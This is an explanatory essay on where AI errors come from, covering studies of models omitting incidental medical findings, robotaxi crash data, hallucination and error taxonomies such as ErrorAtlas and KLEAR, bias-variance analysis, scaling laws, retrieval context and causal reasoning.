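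With the open request, the models mentioned the finding almost every time. When asked for a work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the finding in 8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of them mentioned it when told to report only the nodule. In a smaller test of three more advanced models, GPT-5 omitted the finding in every valid response to both narrow requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted it in nearly every one. Claude Opus 4.8 still reported it between 83% and 96% of the time.

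One objection is that a model told to report only the nodule did as it was told. Shin replies that instructions also cause the human error, because viewers miss the gorilla when asked to count passes. The parallel is weaker than this suggests, because the viewers were free to mention the gorilla and many never became aware of it, whereas the models were under a strict instruction to mention nothing but the nodule. The request for a work-up is better evidence, since it contained no such ban and a doctor who noticed a collapsing lung would be expected to mention it.

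The error rates of models and radiologists can't be compared directly, because a gorilla in a scan is hard to see and medically irrelevant, while the models' cases stated the dangerous finding in words. In the study, the models' errors depended strongly on the request. The same model, given the same case, omitted a fatal condition when asked a narrower question but reported it when asked a broader one. A hospital can change the wording of a request far more easily than it can change what its radiologists notice.

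### Fewer crashes and stranger ones

Driving provides a large comparison outside the laboratory. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, and found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Then, in November 2026, several of the company's cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company said nobody was hurt and no cars collided. Its service on city streets continued.

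The two reports are compatible. The injury rate is an average over all the roads and conditions in which the cars drove, and freeway closures are a tiny share of them. A system can be much safer than people on average and still be much worse in a rare situation that most drivers would handle without thinking. The company's analysis is good evidence that its cars prevent injuries where they normally operate, but weak evidence about any particular kind of unusual event.

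### Do human errors excuse those of machines?

Turing asked for "fair play" for machines that sometimes err, and the evidence about people supports him up to a point. Employers hire accountants even though most accountants would fail Wason's task. A machine that replaces a person should be judged against what the person would have done with the same cases. If a machine drives with an 82% lower rate of injuries than human drivers, there is a strong case for using it despite its errors, because rejecting it would mean more injuries.

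The claim is weaker when machines' errors differ in kind from people's, because institutions have adapted to human errors. Employers limit drivers' hours because tired people make more mistakes, and teachers give beginners easy work because people who can do hard problems can usually do easy ones. That assumption fails for a model that solves a famous puzzle but not a trivial variant of it. Part of the difference, however, is that human errors are more familiar. Before 1983, few people would have predicted that 92% of a group of undergraduates would accept an invalid argument. Psychologists can now predict such a result because they have long studied human errors, and similar study could make machines' errors more predictable.

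Awareness of error also matters, because a worker who notices an error can stop or ask for help. Evidence from CogBattery suggests that people are better than most open-weight models at stating how sure they are. But people are often confident and wrong, and their explanations can mislead. Evans and colleagues interpreted some participants' explanations as rationalizations of answers they had already chosen because of their beliefs. An organization that relies on people to report their own errors will therefore catch many slips but few of what Reason called mistakes.

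The most distinctive problem with machines is that one system can do the work of thousands of people. Suppose that 1,000 drivers meet the same unusual road sign, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it. About ten will misread it, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. Now suppose that 1,000 cars run identical software, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it misread the sign every time. The expected number of errors is again ten, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but a hospital or a road network can absorb ten scattered errors much more easily than 1,000 at once.

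Human errors are not fully independent either. Most of Wason's students left out the same card, so a committee of them would probably have left it out too. Copies of a program are an extreme case of this problem, but one repair can correct every copy, whereas each new driver has to learn the same lesson. Somebody has to find the repair first, and Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that Waymo had no fix yet for one of the two faults.

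## What do classifications of AI errors show about their sources?

The right fix for an error depends on its cause, but the same wrong answer can have many causes. Suppose a language model is asked for a composer's birth year and its answer is marked wrong. The training text may have omitted the year or contained a misprint. It may have contained the right year, but the model failed to store it or confused the composer with a relative of the same name. The answer key may also be wrong.

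When a model gives the wrong year for an event, researchers can classify the error by its symptom, a false date, or by the ability that seems to be missing, such as recalling facts. Neither label directly shows whether the error is intrinsic, because that depends on what would remove it. More data might help if the training text omitted the year. If the answer key is wrong, no change to the model will help, and the error has nothing to do with statistical association. Only a classification by cause separates these cases, but it is also the hardest kind to make because a wrong answer rarely reveals its cause.

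### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Classifications of hallucinations use the word "intrinsic" to describe a symptom rather than a cause. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the model's input. For example, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the model's summary says that the regulator rejected it. An extrinsic hallucination conflicts with the training data or with reality. A second distinction is between factuality, whether a statement is true, and faithfulness, whether it follows the input.

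The error in the Ebola summary is "intrinsic" in Cossio's sense, but it was probably avoidable. The article contains the right answer, so neither the task nor a lack of data forced the model to get it wrong.

Definitions also differ between papers. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts a statement as extrinsic if the source text cannot confirm it, even if it is true. If the summary correctly named the vaccine's manufacturer but the article did not mention it, the name would be an extrinsic hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a newer scheme, HalluLens, in which anything unsupported by the information supplied with the question is intrinsic. Under that scheme, the manufacturer's name would be an intrinsic hallucination.

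*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the distinction between factuality and faithfulness confuses the source of an error with the standard for judging it. It instead separates errors that contradict the input from errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. But a model can have such a gap either because its training text lacked the fact or because it failed to retrieve a fact that the text contained. The argument from finite data applies only to the first case.

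Cossio also groups the causes of errors into data (such as outdated training text), model (such as step-by-step generation) and prompt (such as deliberately misleading questions). This list can help someone fix errors, but it doesn't show how many errors each cause produces. He also concludes from the diagonal proof by Xu and colleagues that hallucination is inevitable, but that proof doesn't explain particular errors.

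### Failures that a survey calls fundamental

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classifies failures by the type of reasoning involved and by the type of failure. The reasoning may be informal, such as everyday and social judgment, formal, such as logic and mathematics, or embodied, which concerns the physical world. Fundamental failures affect many tasks and, according to the paper, are usually intrinsic to the architecture of language models. Other failures are limited to particular applications, and robustness problems appear when a small change in a question alters the answer.

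A failure can be widespread without being caused by the architecture. Song and colleagues class the "reversal curse" as fundamental. A model that has learned "A is B" from its training text often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". Yet they also cite evidence that BERT, an older language model, does not have this problem. BERT learns statistical associations too, so learning them does not always produce the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that GPT-type models are trained in one direction, predicting only what comes next, whereas BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Developers have reduced the problem by adding reversed versions of facts to the training text.

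Their account of human-like biases in models also mixes several causes. Models may learn a bias from human writing or from human raters who reward biased answers. They may also favour information because of its position, since each word can draw only on earlier words. Each of these three causes would need a different fix.

The list also includes errors in counting letters. A model may receive a whole word as one token, so it must have learned the word's spelling to count its letters. A model that read individual characters would not have that difficulty, though it might still miscount.

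Much of the survey's evidence comes from models released before 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra has since made almost no errors on easy tests of arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks. So some failures that looked fundamental did not last, at least on easy problems.

### Sorting 7,000 failures

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* is the largest attempt to count errors by kind, covering 83 language models and 35 sets of test questions. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each set, 7,049 in all, and sorted them into 17 categories.

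The language model gpt-oss-120b sorted the errors in two stages. In the first, it received the question, the wrong response, the reference answer if there was one, and up to three correct responses from other models. It listed what a correct solution needed, checked the wrong response against each item, and gave the first major error a short name. In the second, it grouped these names into categories, revised the categories as it processed more names, and assigned each name to a category.

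The table gives the eight most common categories, with their shares on three tests of difficult knowledge, science and mathematics for comparison:

| Error | All 35 sets | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 8% |
| Misinterpreted specification | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 12% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22% |
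| Output formatting error | 7.7% | Under 1% |
| Irrelevant content | 7.1% | Under 1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 3% |

Omissions are the most common error partly because of which tests were included. Fourteen of the 35 test sets require models to call software functions with exactly the right inputs, and eight involve medical questions or documents. Another tests whether models follow detailed instructions. None is a set of short factual questions like SimpleQA. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also left out many tasks on which models give a bare answer, because it leaves little to analyze. That choice probably excluded many simple failures of recall.

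Some of the omissions are debatable. When asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o replied that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and described its use and risks. The reference answer listed tolcapone and 13 inactive ingredients, so the analyst recorded an omission. A pharmacist might want that list, but many patients would not, and the question could be read either way.

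Other omissions are clearly the model's errors. One problem asked for all positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 in its working but gave only one as its final answer. The omission did not result from missing knowledge or incorrect arithmetic.

Whether factual error ranks low depends on the categories as well as the tests. When people classified GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 35% to a lack of specific knowledge. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues came close to the human results with a set of categories built for that test alone. Many errors fit more than one category. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give the example of the false statement that "mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome", which could be a factual error or a confusion about what different molecules do.

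A second language model accepted 89% of the analyses behind ErrorAtlas. But when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's instructions and compared the labels in 100 cases, the two labels referred to different errors in 25 of them. They present the method as a way to find the sources of failure, yet they also write that the correct responses help the analyst compare outputs "rather than diagnose root causes". The second description is more accurate. ErrorAtlas is a useful record of what went wrong in the responses, which came mostly from models well behind the best of late 2026, but it contains little evidence about why those errors occurred.

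### Missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge

*KLEAR* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) examines 5,808 wrong answers that three Korean language models gave to 7,340 multiple-choice questions on Korean culture, language and professional subjects. It looks for two kinds of failure. A model may lack the knowledge a question requires, or it may have that knowledge but fail to reason correctly from it. For example, deposit insurance in South Korea covers savings up to a limit at each bank. A model asked how to protect a large sum may lack this rule, or it may have the rule but fail to infer that the saver should divide the money among several banks. GPT-5.4 compared each model's reasoning with a worked solution and classified each error by its main reason.

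| Main reason | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge was missing or wrong | 3,422 | 58.9% |
| The model misapplied relevant knowledge | 1,736 | 29.9% |
| The question was defective | 342 | 5.9% |
| The answer was missing or invalid | 262 | 4.5% |
| The question lacked a necessary passage, table or figure | 45 | 0.8% |

One other answer fit none of the descriptions. How errors rank by frequency depends partly on the test. Failures of knowledge are about ten times as common here as factual errors are in ErrorAtlas, largely because 61% of the questions here require only recall. Only two of the 5,808 answers had the right formula and inputs but a wrong calculation, whereas computation errors made up 22% of failures on the three tests in the earlier table.

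Kim and colleagues also tested their labels by supplying the necessary knowledge to two of the models. If the labels identified the causes of errors, the added knowledge should correct failures of knowledge and leave most failures of application uncorrected. It corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the answers that recalled a fact incorrectly, but also 75.9% and 78.9% of those that apparently stated the right rule but were wrong about when it applied.

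Many of the second group may really have lacked knowledge of an exception to the rule. But stating the knowledge may also have drawn the models' attention to the relevant point, and some answers might have changed on a second try anyway. The labels give some information about causes but do not establish them. Kim and colleagues likewise call these results diagnostic evidence, not a definitive explanation of individual errors.

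In a further experiment, they kept the required knowledge the same but made it harder to apply. They started with 30 questions that stated how the knowledge applied to the case. For each, they wrote one or more new questions in which the model had to work out whether a rule applied, and others in which it had to choose between competing rules. The share of the Korean models' errors due to misapplied knowledge rose from 37.3% on the original questions to 60.0% on the first type of new question and 76.9% on the second.

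Supplying the knowledge corrected fewer of the errors on the hardest questions, so these models had some trouble applying knowledge. The difficulty varied by model. Without help, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both kinds of new question, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% to 81.7%. Kim and colleagues selected these questions for difficulty, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

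### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, avoided the need to interpret a model's reasoning by asking the same question many times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which repeats on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The error is the average squared distance from 1. If a model is right on a share q of its attempts, its average score is q and its error is 1 − q, which splits into a bias² of (1 − q)² and a variance of q(1 − q).

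| Right answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". Their main results use a logarithmic loss, but they report similar patterns with squared error. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts per question. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the minimum of a mathematical function.

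Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were less consistent in the group with longer reasoning. This doesn't prove that length causes inconsistency, since a model may write more when it is already unsure. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4.

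As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Bias and variance are symptoms of an error's source, and the same source can produce either. A model that has never seen a person's birthday might name a different date on every attempt, which would count mostly as variance, or the same wrong date every time, which would count as bias. Bias can also come from a shortcut or a misread question. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes, so if a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer would appear to have pure bias.

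Dividing errors into bias and variance is still useful in practice, because averaging many attempts, or voting among them, can reduce variance but not bias. The division doesn't show what would happen if developers trained the model again, since every attempt comes from the same trained model.

### Does a better model look less consistent?

In the last table, error-incoherence (variance as a share of error) equals accuracy. A model that is right in one of ten attempts and a model that is right in nine of ten both have a variance of 0.09, but the more accurate model has nine times the error-incoherence.

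*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows that the main version of the measure has a stronger form of this problem. When each attempt is a single letter and the most common answer is right, almost all of the error counts as variance. In the paper's example, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once scores 0.125. A model's score can therefore rise because the model has improved.

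On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest by four measures other than error-incoherence, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. But error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of those families. The claim that larger models become less consistent on hard questions therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

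This criticism applies less to the finding about longer reasoning. The leading models gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter. Accuracy was also lower on the questions that prompted longer reasoning. The measure tends to fall with accuracy, so it should have fallen on those questions, but it rose. In the comparison of attempts at the same question, accuracy hardly changed.

Graham and colleagues also note that varied answers need not be errors. An ambiguous question can have several reasonable readings, and a model with no preference may choose differently each time. Earlier researchers had forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, and the choices varied. When others added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both ambiguity and lack of preference, and asked each one 20 times.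 Models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves. Rarely contradicting themselves doesn't show that the models were right, since a model can repeat the same false claim 20 times.

### Which errors could be intrinsic?

Some categories in these classifications fit one of the five meanings of "intrinsic" better than another, although none of the classifications was designed to separate those meanings. The table marks where matching a category to a meaning is only an inference.

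| Kind of error | Sense of "intrinsic" it may fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong fact | Finite data, if the training text lacked the fact | Inference: supplying facts usually helps, but does not show why the model lacked them |
| Misjudged condition or exception | The aim of being right on average, if the model learned a shortcut | Inference |
| One wrong step in a long calculation | Generating answers step by step | Inference |
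| Contradiction of a supplied text | The aim of being right on average, or generating answers step by step | Inference: the text settles the answer, which rules out the task and missing data |
| Omitted requirement or misread instruction | The task, if the request was unclear; otherwise perhaps the aim of being right on average | Inference |
| Reversal curse | None: one-way training appears to cause it | Evidence from BERT and from training on reversed facts |
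| Answers that change between attempts | Generating answers step by step, or finite data | Researchers measured the variation, but its source is an inference |
| Defective question or answer key | None: the fault is in the test | GPT-5.4 compared the questions with worked solutions |
| Wrong format or faulty tool call | Usually none | Inference: developers can often change the software or the instructions |

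The limits of computation do not appear in the table. The tests consist almost entirely of questions whose answers people already know, so a proof that no program can answer some questions explains few of the failures. The task itself should also make few errors unavoidable on such tests, except where a question is ambiguous or is missing a passage needed to answer it.

Some tool errors come from the model and others from the tool itself. In ErrorAtlas, 2.8% of failures involve a missing, wrong or unnecessary tool call. The model decides when and how to call a tool, so its training may be partly responsible for these failures. If the model makes the right call and a search engine returns an outdated page, the fault lies with the search engine. Formatting errors are often easier to prevent, because software can reject an output that breaks the required format and request another.

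Faults in the tests will account for a growing share of recorded errors as models improve. In KLEAR, 387 of the 22,020 answers from the three models, or about 1.8%, came from defective or incomplete questions. If that rate is right, a model that made no mistakes of its own would still score only about 98% on those questions. Repeating the questions would not reveal the problem, because the model would give the same correct answers and they would be marked wrong against the answer key each time.

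## Can more data, more context or another kind of learning remove errors?

A wrong answer key is easy to correct once someone notices it. Errors that come from the model, or from the information it had, need other remedies. Developers usually train larger models on more data or supply more information with the question. Critics of statistical learning have proposed deeper changes, such as a different training goal, explicit models of cause and effect, or written rules alongside learned patterns.

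### Larger models and more data

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's average loss on new text from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) fitted one to more than 400 models, with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those results from a published chart, they found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit is

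L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, but the first is a constant floor.

The table applies this formula to models with 20 training tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient ratio. The model in each row has ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training data as the previous one, so training it takes about 100 times as much computation.

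| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | 0.399 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.955 | 0.176 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.878 | 0.077 |

Each step removes about 56% of the loss remaining above the floor, so each hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the formula. The floor is also uncertain. The original fit put it at 1.6934, and the two estimates differ by more than the last reduction in the table.

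Such predictions can be very accurate over shorter distances. Bu, Han and colleagues (*Universal scaling law*, 2026) used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to forecast the loss of one with 7 billion, and were within 0.5% throughout its training. Under their law, halving the loss above the floor takes about 2,000 times as much computation, compared with about 50 times under the law in the table. The two figures are not directly comparable because the laws come from different models and training methods, but under both laws each further halving multiplies the computation again.

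*Effective Frontiers* (2026) attributes these diminishing returns to the long tail of rare patterns in the data. Suppose the kth most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/k². The 1,000th then comes up about once in 1.6 million cases, so a system needs millions of examples to learn the first 1,000 facts. All rarer facts together make up 0.06% of cases. Cutting that to 0.006% means learning the first 10,000 facts, and the 10,000th comes up about once in 160 million cases. Reducing the share of unfamiliar cases by a factor of ten therefore takes about 100 times as much data.

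More data can correct errors about facts that the training text lacked, and more parameters leave more room to store those facts. But a larger collection of text also mentions new obscure people for the first time, so some facts will always appear only once. Neither more data nor more parameters will reduce the Bayes error. Adding random examples is also a very inefficient way to correct a rule that fails only on ties, because they rarely include one.

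### Why a floor in loss is not a floor in wrong answers

*Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) equates the constant in the scaling law with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty about the next token that would remain for a model of unlimited size with unlimited data. A loss of 1.8172 corresponds to a choice among about six equally likely tokens. Much of this uncertainty is about which of several acceptable words a writer will use, so the constant shouldn't be read as a permanent error rate.

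Suppose that half of the people who answer "What is the capital of France?" begin with "Paris" and half with "The". The best possible model gives each word a probability of 50%, so its loss on that word is ln 2, or 0.69. Whichever word it picks, it can go on to give a correct answer. Now suppose the model must predict the result of a future coin toss. The best possible loss on "heads" or "tails" is again 0.69, but a model that has to name the result will be wrong half the time. The same minimum loss can therefore correspond to an error rate of zero or of 50%.

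Researchers therefore have to measure how a falling loss affects wrong answers. Models trained on the same collection of text to the same loss have similar abilities, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), but ability does not always change predictably with loss, and a lower loss can even go with worse performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases.

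Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. For models with up to 17 billion parameters, they found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests followed a simple power law in the training budget. Their result does not contradict the others, because they predicted accuracy directly from the budget rather than from the loss. A developer may be able to forecast a score on a familiar test, but shouldn't assume that a particular kind of error is becoming rarer just because the loss is falling.

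### Supplying the missing information

Suppose 70% of the people who ask a travel assistant for hotels in Cambridge mean the English city, and 30% mean the one in Massachusetts. An assistant that must answer from the request alone will be wrong at least 30% of the time. If it asks which city the user means, that source of error disappears, because the task has changed and the assistant now has the information it needs. Retrieval works the same way when the missing information, such as a hotel's current prices, is in a document.

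Majumdar proves that extra context can never lower a task's reliability ceiling, though it won't settle a matter of taste. He counts calculators among the aids that raise the ceiling, but by his own definition arithmetic already has the highest possible ceiling. A calculator helps with a question such as 127 × 82 by replacing an unreliable procedure with a reliable one, not by adding information. The model still has to call the calculator when it is needed and enter the right numbers.

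The theorem also assumes the best possible use of the context, and real models fall short of that. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on artificial documents. A program created the documents by filling templates with facts from a database, so the right answers were known in advance and could not have been in the training text. The models received about 32,000 tokens of text. On questions that required finding a fact in one document, the most accurate model was right 98.2% of the time and failed on the rest even though the text contained the answers.

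Other questions had no answer in the documents, so the right response was to say so. The best model still made up an answer 1.2% of the time, and the median model about 25% of the time. Models that were good at finding facts could still invent answers often. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but made up answers to 53% of the unanswerable questions.

Models often made more errors when given more text. The accuracy of one large model, Qwen3 Coder 480B, fell from 93% to 82% on single-document questions when the text grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. None of the 11 models that Roig tested at the longer length kept its rate of invented answers below 10%. Longer inputs contain more irrelevant material, so adding documents just in case can reduce accuracy.

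Roig works for an AI vendor, and the study did not include closed models or the newest systems of late 2026, which may do better. But the documents were enough to determine the correct answer to every question, so the remaining errors must have come from how the models used the text.

Error rates seem higher for long answers, which have more room for mistakes. In a small test, *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) found at least one hallucination in 12 of 40 responses based on supplied documents. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from its sources, had errors in 2 of 15 responses, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT. In real use, a search may retrieve the wrong page or an outdated one, and the answer will then be false even if the model reproduces the page accurately.

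### Chosen examples and questions to a teacher

Extra context does not change what a model has learned. If the model has learned "larger" when the rule is "at least as large", it needs examples in which the two values are equal. Random sampling is a poor way to find these examples, but a teacher who knows the rule can choose them.

Suppose a learner has to work out that the passing mark in an exam is 50. It uses the maximum-margin method, which draws the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. If random examples include a fail at 43 and a pass at 58, with nothing in between, the learner puts the boundary at 50.5 and wrongly fails a student who scored 50. A teacher could instead show just two examples, a fail at 49 and a pass at 50. The boundary then falls at 49.5, which classifies every whole-number mark correctly.

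György and colleagues prove a similar result for any linear rule on inputs of d binary digits. Some set of at most 2d + 2 examples leads a maximum-margin learner to a rule that is correct on every input. Comparing two 32-digit binary numbers involves 64 digits, so 130 well-chosen examples are enough. But no learner can reliably distinguish "larger" from "at least as large" using fewer than about 2.1 billion random examples.

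A learner can also ask for the information it needs. In Dana Angluin's original account of exact learning, the learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks for the right answer on an input that the learner picks. An equivalence query proposes a complete rule, which the teacher either accepts or refutes with a counterexample. A learner that proposed "larger" would get a tie, such as 5 and 5, as a counterexample and could correct its rule at once. Membership queries can be just as efficient. A learner can find a threshold among a million numbers in about 20 questions by asking about the middle number, discarding the half that the answer rules out, and repeating.

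These results may not carry over to large neural networks. Which examples make a good set depends on the learner as well as the rule, and György and colleagues expect the small sets that suit a maximum-margin learner to work very badly for a network. With so little data, many rules fit, and nothing in the training favors the intended one. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest one may be infeasible. In their simulations, even a linear learner trained by gradient descent on a good set was slow to reach the exact rule.

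Another difficulty is finding a teacher who can say whether a proposed rule is right on every input. The teacher must already know the rule and be able to compare it with the learner's, which nobody can do for a general language model. Developers use a cruder method, searching for failures and adding them to the training data. Worked solutions may be a more practical form of teaching, as they were for the small networks that Papazov and colleagues trained to add. But no teaching method helps with facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays, unless an example states them.

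### What association cannot tell about causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, thinks the problem lies in what systems learn about the world. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, summarises Pearl's "ladder of causation". The lowest level is association, such as the fact that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next is intervention, such as what will happen to my headache if I take an aspirin. At the top are counterfactuals, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. Pearl holds that machine learning operates almost entirely at the lowest level, and that passively observed data is not enough to answer questions at the higher levels.

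Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 patients, half with a mild form of an illness and half with a severe form. Doctors gave a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Form of illness | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All patients | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points in both groups, yet patients who took it recovered less often overall. Severity is a confounder, because it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. A program that sees only the bottom row will correctly predict that treated patients do worse. A doctor who relied on that prediction to choose treatments would withhold a drug that works. If all 1,000 patients took the drug, 65% would recover, and if none did, 55% would. This calculation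 takes the recovery rate for each form of the illness and weights it by how common that form is:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ_s P(recovery | drug, s) · P(s)

Here s is the severity, and "do" marks an intervention, in which someone gives the drug to everyone regardless of severity.

Recording the severity is not enough by itself. Suppose instead that a coin toss decided who took the drug, and that "mild" and "severe" describe how the illness developed afterwards. The illness then became severe in 400 of the 500 patients who took the drug, compared with 100 of the 500 who did not. The bottom row now gives the right answer, which is that the drug is harmful. The table is identical in both stories, and a billion more patients of the same kind would not show which story is true. Choosing between them requires knowing how the data arose.

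Pearl is therefore right about passive observation, and neither scale nor a lower Bayes error would remove this error. But the limit may not apply to every system that learns associations. A language model's training text includes reports of experiments and explanations of causes, as well as tables of what occurred together. A system that can act can also run its own experiments. Bishop mentions a 2019 DeepMind result in which a network trained by trial and error learned to solve problems that involved causal structure.

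The drug table is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In recent tests by Avena and colleagues, language models did worse on this paradox than on other famous ones, which gives some reason for caution. But the tests measured probabilistic reasoning in general, so they provide little evidence of how well the models would predict the effect of an intervention.

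### Would understanding prevent errors?

Bishop's objection goes further than Pearl's. He argues that no computation can understand anything, so a program that reasons about causes would not understand them either. His examples of the resulting errors include Apple's assistant Siri, which added "a litre of books" to a shopping list, and an image classifier that classified a slightly altered toy turtle as a rifle from every angle tested. Such changes do not fool people, he says, because people understand what a turtle is.

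One of his main arguments is John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with an English rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he returns answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese. A computer also only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Defenders of machine understanding reply that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands.

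The Chinese room argument is a poor explanation of errors, whether or not it is right about understanding. It assumes that the answers leaving the room are as good as a native speaker's. If such a room is possible, a system can answer well without understanding. A pocket calculator, for example, doesn't understand multiplication but gets 127 × 82 right every time.

Bishop also relies on Lucas and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem and on his own argument about consciousness. He notes that one can match the successive states of a rock to the steps of any program running on a known input. If running the program were enough to produce conscious experience, the rock would be conscious too, which he considers absurd. This argument is about conscious experience, which a system could lack without making any mistakes.

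Bishop's examples are stronger evidence than his philosophical arguments because they show systems relying on incidental features. However, researchers can measure and reduce this kind of statistical shortcut without settling what understanding is. The examples also come from systems of 2019 or earlier. Bishop is right that causal models would not remove every error, but a simpler reason is that a causal model can be wrong.

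### Dividing the work between learning and rules

Symbolic systems, which apply explicit written rules to symbols, were common long before language models and have different weaknesses. Van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, write that learning systems need a lot of data, are hard to interpret and often transfer knowledge poorly to new tasks. Symbolic systems handle noise and exceptions poorly, need experts to write down their knowledge, and can have too many combinations to search.

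Hybrid systems are designed to give each part the work it does well. In one common design, a learned component turns raw data, such as a photograph or a sentence, into symbols, and a symbolic component reasons from them. In the Go program AlphaGo, learned components instead evaluate positions and suggest promising moves, and a conventional search procedure uses their output to explore how the game might continue.

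If a problem is already in symbolic form, as in formal mathematics, a hybrid of a learned component and explicit rules can be very reliable. The learned component guides the search, and the rules determine which steps are valid. György and colleagues point out that bad suggestions then slow the system down but don't make its answers wrong. They give the game-playing program AlphaZero as one example, but rules guarantee only the property they check. In a game, they guarantee that a move is legal, and a legal move can still lose the game.

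Most questions arrive in ordinary language, so something has to translate them for the symbolic component. Suppose a club's rule is "Only members may enter", and a learned translator turns it into "All members may enter". If Ben is a member, the symbolic component will prove that he may enter. The proof is valid, but its conclusion doesn't follow from the original rule, because the club could also require a ticket.

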